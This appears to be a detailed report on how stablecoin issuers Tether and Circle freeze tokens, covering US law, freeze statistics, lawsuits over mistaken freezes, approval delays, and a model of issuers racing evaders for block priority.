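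Only a company formed in the United States can become a licensed issuer under the GENIUS Act, so the Act reaches Tether's USDT indirectly. The Act bars exchanges and similar businesses from offering or selling a payment stablecoin to people in the United States unless the issuer has a license or is a foreign company that meets certain requirements. Treasury also has to judge whether the foreign company's home country has regulation comparable to the US system. If these conditions weren't met, Tether could lose access to US exchanges, but USDT would still move on every blockchain where it exists.

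### July 2026: $130 million tied to Iran's central bank

On 14 July 2026 OFAC added blockchain addresses tied to Iran's central bank to the sanctions list, and Tether froze four of them on Tron. InternetUA's *Тether заморозила пов’язані з Іраном $131 млн* (2026) gives the amounts as $85.47 million, $30.96 million, $12.3 million and $1.28 million. The total is $130.0 million, slightly less than the $131 million in the article's headline and in line with the Treasury's figure of over $130 million. The updated sanctions list includes two more addresses and links the wallets to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as well as the central bank.

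Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had frozen the money, according to AFP's *US expands sanctions targeting Iran oil, cryptocurrency sectors* (2026). Strictly speaking, Tether froze the tokens, while Treasury made the designation. If Tether had refused, Treasury could have threatened or punished the company but could not have frozen them itself.

Tether also acted much faster than it had in 2022. According to InternetUA, an analyst known as Specter was among the first to report the freeze, and it emerged only later that the wallets were on the sanctions list. Tether may therefore have known of the listing in advance. Advance notice would let the issuer freeze the tokens before a public listing warned the holder, who could otherwise move them. It would also answer Tether's 2022 objection, since a freeze coordinated with the authorities is unlikely to surprise investigators.

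The sum was roughly 1,700 times the 75,000 USDC that The Block counted at the Tornado Cash addresses. OFAC used the same kind of power both times, but the Iranian wallets held a token whose issuer was willing to freeze it, while the ether in Tornado Cash's pools had no issuer.

In August 2026 the US Treasury made it easier to sanction foreign businesses that deal with Iran's digital asset sector, and warned that anyone who helps Iran evade sanctions risks losing access to the US financial system. A company in Tether's position therefore has a strong reason to follow US designations, whether or not a US court could order it to. However, researchers found no public US designation behind more than 94 percent of the freezes they studied.

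### An agent that malfunctions but breaks no law

The purchasing agent from the earlier example keeps paying for market reports that its owner doesn't want. The seller delivers each report. The agent has permission to spend the money, and neither side has stolen anything or dealt with a sanctioned party.

Sanctions law almost certainly does not cover a firm that loses $5,000 to its own software. The executive order that Treasury cited against Tornado Cash applies to cyber-enabled activity from outside the United States that poses a significant threat to the country's security, economy or financial stability. The activity must also have "the purpose or effect" of causing a significant misappropriation of money or information for someone's advantage. A $5,000 loss is far below that threshold. But because "effect" is enough, nobody would have to prove what an agent intended, which could matter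 if foreign agents drained American accounts on a large scale. The Fifth Circuit's decision makes little difference here, because the USDC at an agent's address is ordinary property even if nobody can control the agent.

The GENIUS Act's duty to block, freeze and reject has a similar gap. It covers transactions that violate federal or state law, and paying for 500 lawful reports violates neither. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), Treasury's proposal leaves other laws and court orders to determine when these capabilities are used, and describes the duty as mainly a matter of sanctions. If the fault instead led the agent to pay a designated address, sanctions law would apply. US persons may not make such payments without a license or an exemption, and Treasury's 2022 announcement mentions no exception for mistakes. Circle would then have to freeze the designated address,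 but it would have no similar duty to freeze the agent's.

In some cases, the firm could sue the seller to recover the payments and ask a judge to freeze the seller's address in the meantime. The reported link between the Zama freeze and a civil lawsuit suggests that this route exists outside criminal law. But the firm would need a legal claim, such as mistake, and would have to identify the seller's address and any other address the money had since moved to. The loop would empty the account long before almost any court could act.

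The issuer could still choose to freeze an address at its own discretion. Tether already does this under a policy it calls voluntary, and the Hong Kong whitepaper's category of major risk events could include a large failure of automated payments. No law would require the issuer to act, though, and if it froze the seller's address, a business that had delivered what its customer ordered might complain. A request from the firm to freeze its own address would raise fewer objections, and for USDT that is the address Tether would have to freeze anyway. The firm would first have to convince the issuer that it owns the address. Signing a message with the private key would be good evidence, but the firm can't do that if only the agent holds the key.

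## How Tether and Circle use the power, and whom it hits by mistake

When no law or court order requires or forbids a freeze, each issuer follows its own policy, and these policies have led Tether to freeze far more than Circle. According to AMLBot, Tether froze 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze 372 holding $109 million.

AMLBot says Tether froze about thirty times as much value as Circle and more than thirty times as many addresses. The value ratio is right, but the address counts, 7,268 and 372, give a ratio of only about 20. Part of the gap comes from size, since there is 2.5 times as much USDT as USDC. Part comes from Tron, which had 84 percent of the addresses that Tether froze in 2025, by BlockSec's count. Size and Tron don't explain the whole gap, because on Ethereum alone Tether froze 657 addresses in 2025, almost twice as many as Circle froze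 in three years. However, AMLBot covers only Ethereum and Tron, so it misses any USDC that Circle froze on Solana, Base or other networks.

### Why the totals differ

BlockSec counts 4,163 addresses, holding $1.26 billion in USDT, that Tether froze in 2025, also on Ethereum and Tron. It counts each address once, at its first freeze of the year. A third of the addresses (1,404) were empty when Tether froze them, and the 275 that held at least $1 million had three-quarters of the money. Tether froze 1,158 addresses in July, nearly three times as many as in any other month. BlockSec suspects a coordinated police operation, and also suggests that Tether wanted to show it was complying with the GENIUS Act, which became law that month, but the monthly counts are consistent with either explanation.

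Tether destroyed $698 million in USDT in 2025. BlockSec describes this as 55.6 percent of the frozen value, but the comparison is inexact because Tether may have frozen some of those tokens in earlier years. In June 2025 it destroyed $239 million, more than it froze in any month that year.

Tether's own totals are larger than AMLBot's mainly because they cover more years. PYMNTS's *Token Freezes Force CFOs to Rethink Stablecoin Risk* reports that by April 2026 Tether had frozen $4.2 billion since its launch, including $3.5 billion since 2023. The $3.5 billion is close to AMLBot's $3.29 billion plus the $182 million that Tether froze at five Tron addresses in January 2026, which together make $3.47 billion. The other $0.7 billion would date from before 2023.

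Tether's total has risen quickly since. Later in April it froze $344 million at two Tron addresses on information from US authorities, which took the total past $4.4 billion (yyctrader, *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*). By November it was over $7 billion (채, 2026, *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동*). Much of the increase came from the October theft at Binance, after which Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*). These totals count everything Tether has ever frozen, so they do not show how much is frozen today.

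The same theft changed Circle's record even more. In mid-2026 the blockchain researcher Yury Serov counted at least 119 million frozen USDC, ICIJ reported. The Binance tokens raised Circle's frozen balance about tenfold. The US government is now seeking forfeiture of those tokens, which are worth more than $1.1 billion according to *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026).

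| Token | Period | Addresses | Amount frozen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | 2023–2025, Ethereum and Tron | 7,268 | $3.29 billion | AMLBot |
| USDT | 2025, Ethereum and Tron | 4,163 | $1.26 billion | BlockSec |
| USDT | Launch to April 2026 | Not given | $4.2 billion | Tether's total, in PYMNTS |
| USDT | Launch to November 2026 | Not given | Over $7 billion | Tether's total, in 채 |
| USDC | 2023–2025, Ethereum and Tron | 372 | $109 million | AMLBot |
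| USDC | Frozen balance in mid-2026 | Not given | At least $119 million | Serov, in ICIJ |

Some press reports give the wrong dates for these numbers. Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* gives 372 as the number of addresses Circle has frozen since USDC began, but AMLBot gives that figure for 2023 to 2025. They can't both be right, because USDC's blacklist already had 81 addresses in August 2022.

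### Tether acts on requests, and Circle waits for orders

Tether's legal terms let it freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether thinks it prudent, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk*, the Hong Kong whitepaper. Tether publishes no step-by-step policy, but BlockSec has inferred one from Tether's statements and record. A request from a police agency is usually enough if it comes from an official email domain and cites legal grounds. In urgent cases, Tether has acted on an informal email and received the paperwork later. Tether now works with more than 360 agencies in 73 countries.

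Tether also freezes some addresses before any agency formally asks. Many of these cases come from the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which Tether set up in 2024 with the Tron network and TRM Labs, a firm that traces blockchain payments. The unit had frozen more than $300 million by October 2025. In November 2026 Tether and Tron started another group with the tracing firm Chainalysis. The group aims to block criminal USDT before anyone reports it.

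The best argument for acting early is that a mistaken freeze does less lasting harm than a late one. Moving stablecoins takes seconds, and getting a court order takes far longer. Tether can lift a mistaken freeze, so the holder loses the use of the money only for a time, but if it waits and the suspicion was right, the victim has probably lost the money for good. Scott Simons, a police detective in Milwaukee County, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle refused a police request or the court order came too late. Tether's approach also leaves a role for judges, since it typically destroys and reissues tokens only after a court order.

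Circle's written policy is not to block addresses, with two exceptions. Circle may block an address if not blocking it would threaten the security or reliability of its own network, for example after someone steals the key that creates new USDC. It will also block an address to comply with a law or with an order from a court or authority that has jurisdiction over Circle. A detective's request without a court order fits neither exception, unless some law makes it binding.

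The case for Circle's policy is that requiring an order makes someone with legal authority take responsibility for the request. An issuer that acts on informal requests has to judge whether a police officer has good grounds, often from another continent and after hearing only one side. Hundreds of agencies can ask for freezes, so some requests will be careless and some may be political. In October 2025, Riverstone Consultancy sued Tether for freezing about $44.72 million at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria, according to Law360's *Riverstone Consultancy Inc. v. Tether Holdings Limited et al* (2025). Riverstone argues that this bypassed the proper procedure for freezing assets.

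According to CryptoSlate, however, Circle's broader terms for USDC let it freeze tokens that it determines, "in its sole discretion", may be linked to illegal activity. The terms therefore allow Circle to act on suspicion much as Tether does, but it chooses not to.

### The Drift theft and Circle's reply

That choice drew heavy criticism after 1 April 2026, when hackers stole up to $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. According to Fortune (2026), they had won the trust of people at Drift to get deeper access to its systems. After the theft, they exchanged many kinds of stolen cryptocurrency for USDC, which Circle could freeze, and moved it to another blockchain.

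ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, wrote that Circle had six hours to act while the hackers moved more than $230 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum, or about $640,000 a minute (The Block, *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction*). The hackers used Circle's own service for moving USDC between blockchains. Circle has to approve transfers made through it, so it could have stopped the money there as well as through the blacklist.

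ZachXBT also published a list of 15 cases since 2022 in which he says Circle did too little about illicit funds. He puts the total at more than $420 million, a figure Gizmodo repeated. The list includes Drift, which could account for more than half of that total by his figures.

Drift's customers blamed Circle, and a class action followed. The plaintiffs point out that Circle had frozen 16 unrelated wallets nine days earlier, "demonstrating both the capability and willingness to act". The earlier freeze proves that Circle had the capability, but Circle was following a court order, so the freeze is weak evidence that it was willing to act without one.

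Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that the company freezes wallets only when law enforcement or the courts direct it to, and that it would be a "moral quandary" for a private company to freeze people's money at its own discretion. Circle's blog post *When Open Systems Are Tested* (10 April 2026) describes freezing as an obligation that Circle carries out only when an authority legally compels it, and argues that this limit protects every holder from arbitrary or political interference. It also says that the trading platforms could build in automatic halts, so that the whole burden does not fall on the issuer.

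In the same post, Circle concedes that tools for faster action already exist and blames the law for not authorizing their use. It wants a safe harbor, a rule that would protect issuers from liability if they act quickly and in good faith against suspected crime. Allaire made a similar request at a conference in Seoul, according to *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack* (Inabinet, 2026).

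The request for a safe harbor is the most persuasive part of Circle's reply, because an issuer can now be sued whether or not it freezes funds. Drift's customers are suing Circle for waiting, and several holders are suing Tether for freezing funds. Circle's principle about private discretion is harder to reconcile with its own terms, which claim that discretion. A safe harbor would also make fast freezes less legally risky for the issuer, but unless it came with a quick way to contest them, the losses from mistaken freezes would shift to the people whose money was frozen.

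### Freezing an address that many people share

Waiting for a court order does not prevent mistakes either. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 wallets that exchanges, casinos and currency-trading services used for everyday payments. ZachXBT said the wallets did not appear to be connected. Within days Circle had unfrozen at least one of them, which belonged to the site Goated.com. The court order was sealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it named too many addresses or the court had good reasons for each.

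A business wallet or a pool is the hardest address to freeze fairly. Suppose a lending pool holds $10 million in USDC from many depositors, and a thief adds $500,000. The USDC contract records a single balance of $10.5 million, and Circle cannot freeze only the stolen 4.8 percent. If Circle freezes the pool, it locks up $20 of other people's money for every stolen dollar. If it doesn't, the stolen money can stay there out of reach, and the thief can withdraw it later like any other depositor.

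This problem affects a large part of the market, since almost half of the reserve-backed tokens that Ahmed and Bhattacharya mapped were on exchanges or in programs of this kind. Circle's policy has a separate provision for orders against addresses that hold a platform's commingled funds, and it gives some weight to what Circle "reasonably determines" about them.

Tether ran into the same problem in October 2026, when it briefly froze the vaults of THORChain, a protocol that exchanges coins on one blockchain for coins on another. The vaults hold the pooled assets used for these exchanges, so a freeze affects everyone who has supplied USDT to them and anyone waiting to receive it. Any USDT that customers paid into a frozen vault on Ethereum would also have been stuck there until Tether lifted the freeze.

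Tether lifted the freeze quickly, which probably limited the damage to ordinary users. But a short freeze does little to hold stolen money in a pool unless the pool's operator uses the time to separate it from the other funds, and some pools have no operator who can do that.

### A payment company locked out for more than a year

A mistaken freeze can also affect a single company. Conduit, which uses stablecoins to move money across more than 100 countries, sued Tether in New York in October 2026 over a freeze of $2.76 million in USDT. Conduit calls the frozen wallet the equivalent of its operating bank account (Baird, 2026, *Conduit sues Tether over $2.76 million freeze*).

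Conduit's complaint gives a detailed account, which no court has yet tested. InternetUA's *Conduit подала до суду на Tether через заморожені $2,76 млн у USDT* (2026) summarizes it:

- Brazil's federal police were investigating a company called BULL and a related firm, Onix, which had been a customer of Conduit until 22 April 2025.
- Conduit created the wallet on 20 May 2025, almost a month after Onix left, and says that it never handled Onix's money.
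- The police sent the T3 unit a list of suspicious addresses. Conduit believes that Tether then picked out more addresses by itself, including Conduit's.
- Tether froze the wallet on 24 September 2025. By then it had handled more than 4,400 transactions worth over $1.1 billion.

Conduit says the police have confirmed they never flagged the wallet, and that a Brazilian court has confirmed the company was not under investigation. It asked Tether several times in 2026 to release the money. On 19 August its lawyers set a deadline of five working days, and Conduit says they got no answer. It says it has since lost business, dismissed staff and closed offices.

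If this account is accurate, the mistake came from Tether going beyond what the police asked for. Tracing firms look for links between addresses, and a payment company has links to all its customers, including any who turn out to be criminals. A wallet that handled over $1.1 billion in four months would have many links. Tether may have evidence that Conduit has not seen, but Conduit says Tether has refused to explain the freeze.

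### The $42.4 million that Tether froze before any warrant

A larger case concerns the informal request itself. On 31 August 2026, two Thai businessmen, Nutthawat Rukthammachalern and Natthawat Kasamvilas, sued Tether in New York over 42,417,785.62 USDT at ten Ethereum addresses. Blockchain records show that Tether froze all ten within two and a half minutes on 30 October 2025, according to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*. BlockSec's list of the largest freezes of 2025 includes a $26.12 million freeze on Ethereum that day, which may be one of the ten.

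The two men say Tether acted on an informal request from an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency. When they contacted Tether two days later, the company referred them to the agent. According to their complaint, as reported in iProUP's *Tether enfrenta un nuevo conflicto judicial por el congelamiento de u$s42.4 millones* (2026), nobody gave them a court order or any other legal basis at that point.

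A federal magistrate in North Carolina signed a seizure warrant on 19 February 2026, 112 days after the freeze. The warrant required Tether to destroy the frozen tokens and reissue them to a wallet the government controlled. Five days later, prosecutors announced that they had seized $61 million in USDT that they linked to an alleged scam.

The businessmen base their case on those 112 days, arguing that Tether had no legal authority to hold their property before the warrant, whatever a judge decided later. Tether's terms allow a freeze whenever the company thinks it prudent, but they may not settle the matter, because someone who buys USDT from another holder may never have agreed to them. Tether referred the two men to the agent, which suggests it thinks the investigators, not Tether, must justify the freeze.

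The warrant helps Tether's case for freezing early, because a judge eventually found grounds to seize the money. If Tether had waited for it, as Circle's policy would require, the holders could have emptied all ten addresses in minutes. But the warrant gives no reason for the 112 days the process took. Tether could have frozen the tokens quickly and still set a limit, for instance by releasing them unless a court confirmed the freeze within a few weeks. A ruling that Tether needed authority from the start would make it riskier for any issuer to act on an email, which is also the quickest way for an outsider to get a freeze.

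### Notice, appeal and compensation

Tether gives holders no notice or chance to object before a freeze, which makes sense because a warning would let them move the tokens. It also has no formal public procedure for appeals. BlockSec describes three ways holders have tried to get their money released. The agency behind the freeze can clear them and ask Tether to lift it, which BlockSec believes accounts for most quick releases. Holders can also write to Tether's compliance team, which may not answer soon, or go to court.

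A holder who writes to Tether needs to prove where the money came from, what the payments were for and who owns the address. The law firm EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* adds that the holder should show that the freeze happened because they were near suspicious activity, not because they took part in it. This is difficult if Tether has not said what the activity was.

Circle lifts a freeze once it has formal confirmation that the legal order or security reason behind it no longer applies, according to CryptoSlate. In practice, the holder has to persuade the court or agency, not Circle. This process is clearer than Tether's because the holder has a judge or an official to address, but it is much less useful when the order is sealed, as it was for the 16 business wallets, because the holder may not know what to contest.

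Press reports and law firms often give the odds of release for USDT as 3.6 percent, which counts only the 150 addresses that Tether both froze and released during 2025. BlockSec also reports that Tether removed 383 addresses from its blacklist that year, equal to 9.2 percent of the 4,163 it added. The 383 include those 150 and another 231 that Tether had frozen in earlier years. The remaining two may be the two Tron addresses that Tether released and then froze again during 2025.

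EMM Legal's guide therefore wrongly presents the 3.6 percent as the chance of ever being released. An address frozen in December 2025 had less than a month to be released and counted. BlockSec's estimate for all years is about 6 percent. The usual waiting times, a median of 18.2 days and a maximum of 278, are also incomplete. They cover the 150 addresses but leave out the 231 releases from earlier years, some of which took more than a year.

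These percentages don't measure how often Tether freezes an address by mistake. Tether may release an address because an investigation has ended, even if the freeze was justified. A wrongly frozen address may stay on the blacklist because its holder has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. In 2025, 41 percent of the addresses Tether froze held less than $100 or nothing at the time, so few of those holders would have had much reason to complain.

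A holder can win back frozen tokens only until Tether destroys them. After that, the holder has to pursue whoever received the replacement tokens. In the Thai businessmen's case, 112 days passed between the freeze and the order to destroy the tokens.

A release does not compensate the holder for the time the tokens were frozen. Conduit is asking for the frozen tokens, at least $2.76 million in damages, and the profit Tether has made on the reserves behind the tokens. USDC holders may have a weaker claim against the issuer. According to Circle's *Legal & Privacy* page, only people who are eligible for a Circle account and register one have a right to redeem USDC for dollars. Many USDC holders have no such account, so they cannot demand dollars from Circle for frozen tokens they can no longer sell.

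The issuer keeps earning interest in the meantime, which New York prosecutors have called Circle's motive for not returning stolen money. Until October 2026, the sums were too small to make this very plausible. The 119 million USDC that Serov counted is about 0.17 percent of the supply, so it would have earned Circle roughly $1.1 million of the $658 million its reserves brought in during the third quarter. Adding the $1.1 billion from the Binance theft raises the estimate to nearly $12 million a quarter.

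## How quickly a freeze takes effect

A freeze stops only the tokens still at the address when it takes effect. The freeze delay is the time from the first harmful transfer to that moment. In that time, someone has to notice the problem, the issuer has to decide to act, its key holders have to sign the instruction, and the network has to add it to a block. On Ethereum, adding the instruction to a block usually takes seconds, while noticing the problem and deciding to act can take weeks.

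### Noticing the problem and deciding to act

Issuers often learn of a theft from someone else. In the Binance theft of October 2026, a researcher alerted Tether more than half an hour after the theft, and the freezes began less than half an hour later, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026).

Most victims have no researcher to call Tether for them. AMLBot's *$650,000 USDT Stolen While The Owner Was Traveling* describes a more ordinary case. The victim had to file a police report and prepare the documents Tether requires, and Tether then reviewed the request before freezing all 650,000 USDT. AMLBot was helping the victim and published the case as a success, so this case is weak evidence of how most requests turn out.

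Unlike many blockchain projects, an issuer can decide on a freeze without holding a vote. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes issuer freezes as highly responsive but discretionary. How quickly an issuer responds depends on its policy. Tether can act on an email from the police. Weeks and Kharif (2026) write in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that Circle, until recently, waited for a court order, which could come too late to matter. In the Binance case, however, both issuers acted on requests from the exchange and the US government.

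The day of the week may also affect how long a freeze takes. Of the 4,163 addresses that Tether froze in 2025, BlockSec counted 932 on Saturdays and only 86 on Sundays. An even spread would put about 595 on each day. The pattern suggests that routine requests wait, and BlockSec says Tether may process them in batches. But a few large police operations could also produce this pattern, and Tether might still act on a Sunday in an emergency.

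### The gap between Tether's approvals

After Tether decides to freeze an address, one key holder submits the freeze to the blockchain and at least one other has to confirm it. The address can still move its USDT until the last required confirmation, when the contract adds it to the blacklist. Circle's blacklister can freeze an address with a single transaction, so USDC has no such gap on the blockchain, although Circle's staff may need internal approval first.

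Tether has a good reason to require several people, since a single stolen key would otherwise put every holder at risk.

This protection leaves time for funds to move before a freeze takes effect. In *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals*, AMLBot reports that over $78 million in USDT left addresses on Tron and Ethereum between the submission of a freeze and its execution. In one example, the gap lasted 44 minutes. Newsio's *tether blacklist delay allowed 78m in illicit usdt transfers report* (2025) attributes $49.6 million of the total to Tron and $28.5 million to Ethereum. On Tron, 170 of the 3,480 wallets studied, or 4.9 percent, moved money during the gap, an average of about $292,000 each.

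Tether replied that people should weigh this sum against the more than $2.7 billion it had frozen. The loss is about 3 percent of that amount. CoinGape's *USDT Issuer Tether Under Fire for Multi-Sig Lag Enabling Crypto Laundering* reports that the security firm PeckShield confirmed the delay and called it an operational issue rather than a fault in the contract. If so, Tether could shorten the delay by having its key holders confirm faster.

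Wu and colleagues counted 116 sizable outflows on Ethereum during the gap, worth $73.7 million in total, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. That total is more than twice AMLBot's. Their data covers three and a half more months, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, so the two teams must have counted differently. The 5.3 hours may also overstate the usual gap, since a long gap is more likely to contain an outflow. Even 44 minutes is a long time for automated payments, since the purchasing agent in the earlier example would empty its account in 17 minutes.

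### Waiting for a place in a block

A freeze on Ethereum is an ordinary transaction with no special priority, so it competes on fees for its place in a block. A transfer from the target address succeeds if it executes before the freeze, even in the same block.

The wait is usually short. *Stablecoins* (2022) charts the time between Ethereum blocks from 2015 to 2021, with a median of 14.13 seconds and a maximum of 30.31 seconds. These figures apply only to a transaction that gets into the next block. The paper also notes that a transaction can take days or weeks, or never complete, and that no fee guarantees a delivery time.

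Wu and colleagues found eight USDT freezes between October 2021 and February 2024 that failed because Tether had not authorized enough computation for them to finish. Another freeze stayed pending for more than three hours because its fee could not adjust to the network's minimum price, and 100,000 USDT left the address in the meantime.

Both issuers now pay to have their freezes processed faster. Circle offered fees far above the typical level throughout the period Wu and colleagues studied. Tether's fees were near or below that level at first, then rose sharply from the second half of 2023. Around the end of 2024, both issuers also began sending some freeze transactions privately to block builders.

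These payments go to the people who produce blocks. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is what block producers can earn by choosing which transactions to include and in what order. Wu and colleagues argue that freezes create a new source of MEV, because an issuer and a holder may both be willing to pay to have their transaction processed first. In their view, an issuer's authority in the token contract does not by itself guarantee a freeze.

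### What left before the freezes on Ethereum

To find out how often this matters, Wu and colleagues collected every USDT and USDC freeze on Ethereum from 28 November 2017 to 31 August 2025. They began with 2,418 USDT addresses and 341 USDC addresses, then removed those that did not fit their question:

- They dropped addresses that the issuer later unfroze, along with cases in which Tether had frozen tokens only to recover money someone had sent to the wrong place. This removed 352 USDT addresses and 102 USDC addresses.
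- They dropped shared addresses, such as mixer contracts and exchange deposit clusters, and addresses that had never received the token. This removed another 76 and 116.

That left 1,990 USDT addresses holding $1.41 billion and 123 USDC addresses holding $108 million when the freezes took effect. The filtering removed nearly two-thirds of the USDC addresses, so the USDC results depend heavily on these choices.

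Of the remaining addresses, 146 USDT addresses (7.3 percent) and 23 USDC addresses (18.7 percent) were already empty when the freeze took effect. Another 250 USDT addresses and 7 USDC addresses held less than $1,000. BlockSec reports a much higher share of empty USDT addresses for 2025, 33.7 percent, but its figure covers Tron and includes addresses that never held any USDT.

An empty address doesn't prove that its holder was avoiding a freeze, because the holder may have spent the money normally before anyone suspected anything. Issuers also freeze addresses they know are empty, and BlockSec explains that this keeps people from using them again.

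The timing of the outflows is more informative. Wu and colleagues grouped transfers from the same address into one episode if less than 107 seconds separated each from the next. They kept the 18,432 episodes in which at least $1,000 left the address and the outflow was at least 10 percent of its available money. They then used a statistical model to find natural breaks in the time between each episode and the freeze.

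| Time before the freeze | USDT episodes | USDT moved | Median USDT episode | USDC episodes | USDC moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 242 seconds | 9 | $25.7 million | $3.83 million | 0 | None |
| 242 seconds to 26.5 hours | 494 | $150.9 million | $66,514 | 10 | $30.2 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,232 | $1.55 billion | $69,879 | 99 | $76.1 million |
| More than 88 days | 11,489 | $2.02 billion | $64,000 | 99 | $13.1 million |

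Last-minute outflows are rare but large. Only nine episodes in almost eight years ended within about four minutes of the freeze, and their median size was more than fifty times that of the other USDT episodes. Wu and colleagues exclude outflows from more than 88 days before the freeze because their link to it is too weak. Of the USDT that left in the last 88 days, 90 percent left more than 26.5 hours before the freeze. The median episode in that period came four weeks before the freeze.

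Faster signing and higher fees would have caught fairly little extra money. If Tether had frozen every address four minutes earlier, it would have caught at most about $26 million more. Freezing them all 26.5 hours earlier would have caught at most $177 million, about a tenth of what left in the last 88 days. To catch most of the rest, Tether would have needed better detection and quicker decisions, so that it had grounds to act weeks earlier. Acting on weaker evidence at that stage would probably lead to more mistaken freezes.

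The $1.55 billion is a generous estimate of what an earlier freeze could have saved. Wu and colleagues call all these episodes evasion, but their test measures only size and timing, not motive. If Tether froze the wallet of a payment company like Conduit and never released it, many of the company's ordinary customer payments could count as evasion. Some of the money may also have gone to another address and been frozen there later.

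The result also depends on the 10 percent cutoff. Raising it to 50 percent reduces the number of episodes by 42 percent, to 10,745, although the number of addresses involved falls only from 836 to 719.

Of the $4.05 billion that left the addresses in Wu and colleagues' final dataset, $309 million went to exchanges they classify as compliant, which could still stop the money. They could not classify the recipients of 88 percent of the total, so their description of these exchanges as the primary destination applies only to the money they could trace to a known recipient.

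### A model of the race to go first

Wu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of direct competition between an issuer that wants to freeze a balance and a holder, whom they call the evader, who wants to move it. The block producer wants to earn as much as possible, regardless of who wins. After a public signal, such as a new sanctions listing, the issuer and the evader each decide whether to compete and how much to offer for priority in a single block.

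Let *V* be the balance and *L* the loss the issuer expects if it fails to freeze the money, including fines. The issuer bids *b* and the evader bids *e*. Each also pays a fixed cost to take part, *C* for the issuer and *K* for the evader. The number *r* sets how much a higher bid improves the chance of winning.

```
chance that the freeze wins:   P = b^r / (b^r + e^r)
issuer's expected payoff:      P × L − b − C
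evader's expected payoff:      (1 − P) × (V − e) − K
```

The issuer pays its bid whether it wins or loses, while the evader pays only after it succeeds. Wu and colleagues assume that *L* is at least twice *V*, because US sanctions law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction or $377,700, whichever is greater. They also assume that both sides can reach the same block producers.

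Suppose the balance is $1 million, the issuer expects to lose $2 million if the money escapes, and *r* is 1, which makes each side's chance of winning proportional to its bid. At the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its bid alone, the issuer bids about $489,000 and the evader about $364,000. The issuer wins 57 percent of the time, and block producers collect about $645,000 on average. If the issuer's expected loss rises to $10 million, it bids about $1.66 million to protect the $1 million balance and wins 79 percent of the time.

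Wu and colleagues draw three main results from the model:

1. If penalties are high enough, an issuer cannot afford to stay out of the bidding, because an evader with no competition can win for almost nothing.
2. Fixed costs make it unprofitable to compete over a small balance alone, so a few specialists end up acting for many evaders.
3. As penalties rise relative to the balance, the expected payments to block producers grow without limit.

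The third result also gives issuers a reason to seek control over block building, so they no longer have to bid in every race. Wu and colleagues worry that governments could then influence transaction order through the issuers they regulate.

The model's mathematics is sound, but several of its assumptions fit the data poorly. One is that a public signal starts both sides at the same time. Only 41 of the 2,113 addresses were on OFAC's public list, and Wu and colleagues found public court cases for another 139. They labeled 461 more as likely phishing addresses based on their transfer patterns, and could not explain the remaining 1,472. Some of these freezes may still have had a public trigger, because a hack can become public without a listing or a lawsuit. But when an issuer acts before any public signal, as Tether may have done with the Iranian wallets in July 2026, the two sides don't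 start together.

Cases of a transfer and a freeze competing for the same block are also hard to find in the record. Among the nine last-minute episodes, the shortest time between the last transfer and the freeze was 24 seconds, about two blocks. Wu and colleagues found cases in which a transfer went ahead of a pending freeze, so direct competition does happen, but they have few clear examples.

The predicted payments are far larger than the ones Wu and colleagues observed. With *r* at 1, block producers should collect more than a third of the balance. The evaders' transfers typically carried fees close to the median for their block, and nine out of ten carried no more than about three times that. These fees are tiny compared with the balances at stake, though Wu and colleagues could not see private payments made outside the blockchain, which might be larger.

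The assumed loss of at least twice the balance is also questionable. The legal maximum fine for a large transaction is twice its value, so the expected fine alone would reach that level only if the issuer were certain to receive the full penalty. Wu and colleagues reply that reputational damage and the risk of losing its license increase the issuer's loss, and that the GENIUS Act makes a failed freeze punishable in itself. They may be right, but most of the freezes they studied had no known sanctions listing behind them, and a court might be more lenient with an issuer that tried to freeze the funds but was too late than with one that did nothing.

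The model is therefore more useful as a warning about what stricter penalties could encourage than as a description of how freezes work today. Its basic point holds without these assumptions, because an issuer's freeze has to wait to be processed on any blockchain that treats it as an ordinary transaction.

### Why the Ethereum results may not apply to Tron

Wu and colleagues studied only Ethereum, but most recent USDT freezes happened on Tron. By BlockSec's count, Tron also accounted for $853 million, or about two-thirds, of the value Tether froze in 2025. Tron has few validators and no public auction for places in a block. Wu and colleagues expect the same pressure there would lead issuers to make private arrangements with validators instead of bidding against holders.

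The share of money that leaves in the last few minutes could therefore be higher or lower on Tron than on Ethereum. Tether's approval gap does matter on Tron, since AMLBot's figures show that $49.6 million left addresses there while a freeze still needed another signature. Paying a higher fee would not have saved that money, because Tether's key holders had not finished approving the freezes.

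## What a freeze cannot reach: other assets and the Binance theft

A freeze by Tether or Circle catches only money that is still in that company's own token, however quickly the company acts. Displacement occurs when value moves from a freezable token into assets that the issuer cannot freeze, for example when someone sells USDT for ether. If a thief takes USDT and sells it before Tether freezes it, the amount sold is a loss caused by the delay. Stolen bitcoin that the thief keeps does not count as displacement, because bitcoin has no issuer and a faster freeze would not have helped.

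Holders can also switch to other assets after a freeze. The frozen tokens cannot move, but the freeze gives their holder a reason to sell any other freezable tokens quickly. Even people with nothing to hide may prefer to own something else.

When the thief sells stolen USDT for ether, the USDT stays in circulation, held by the buyer. Tether can still freeze it, but the loss would then fall on the buyer, who may have known nothing about the theft.

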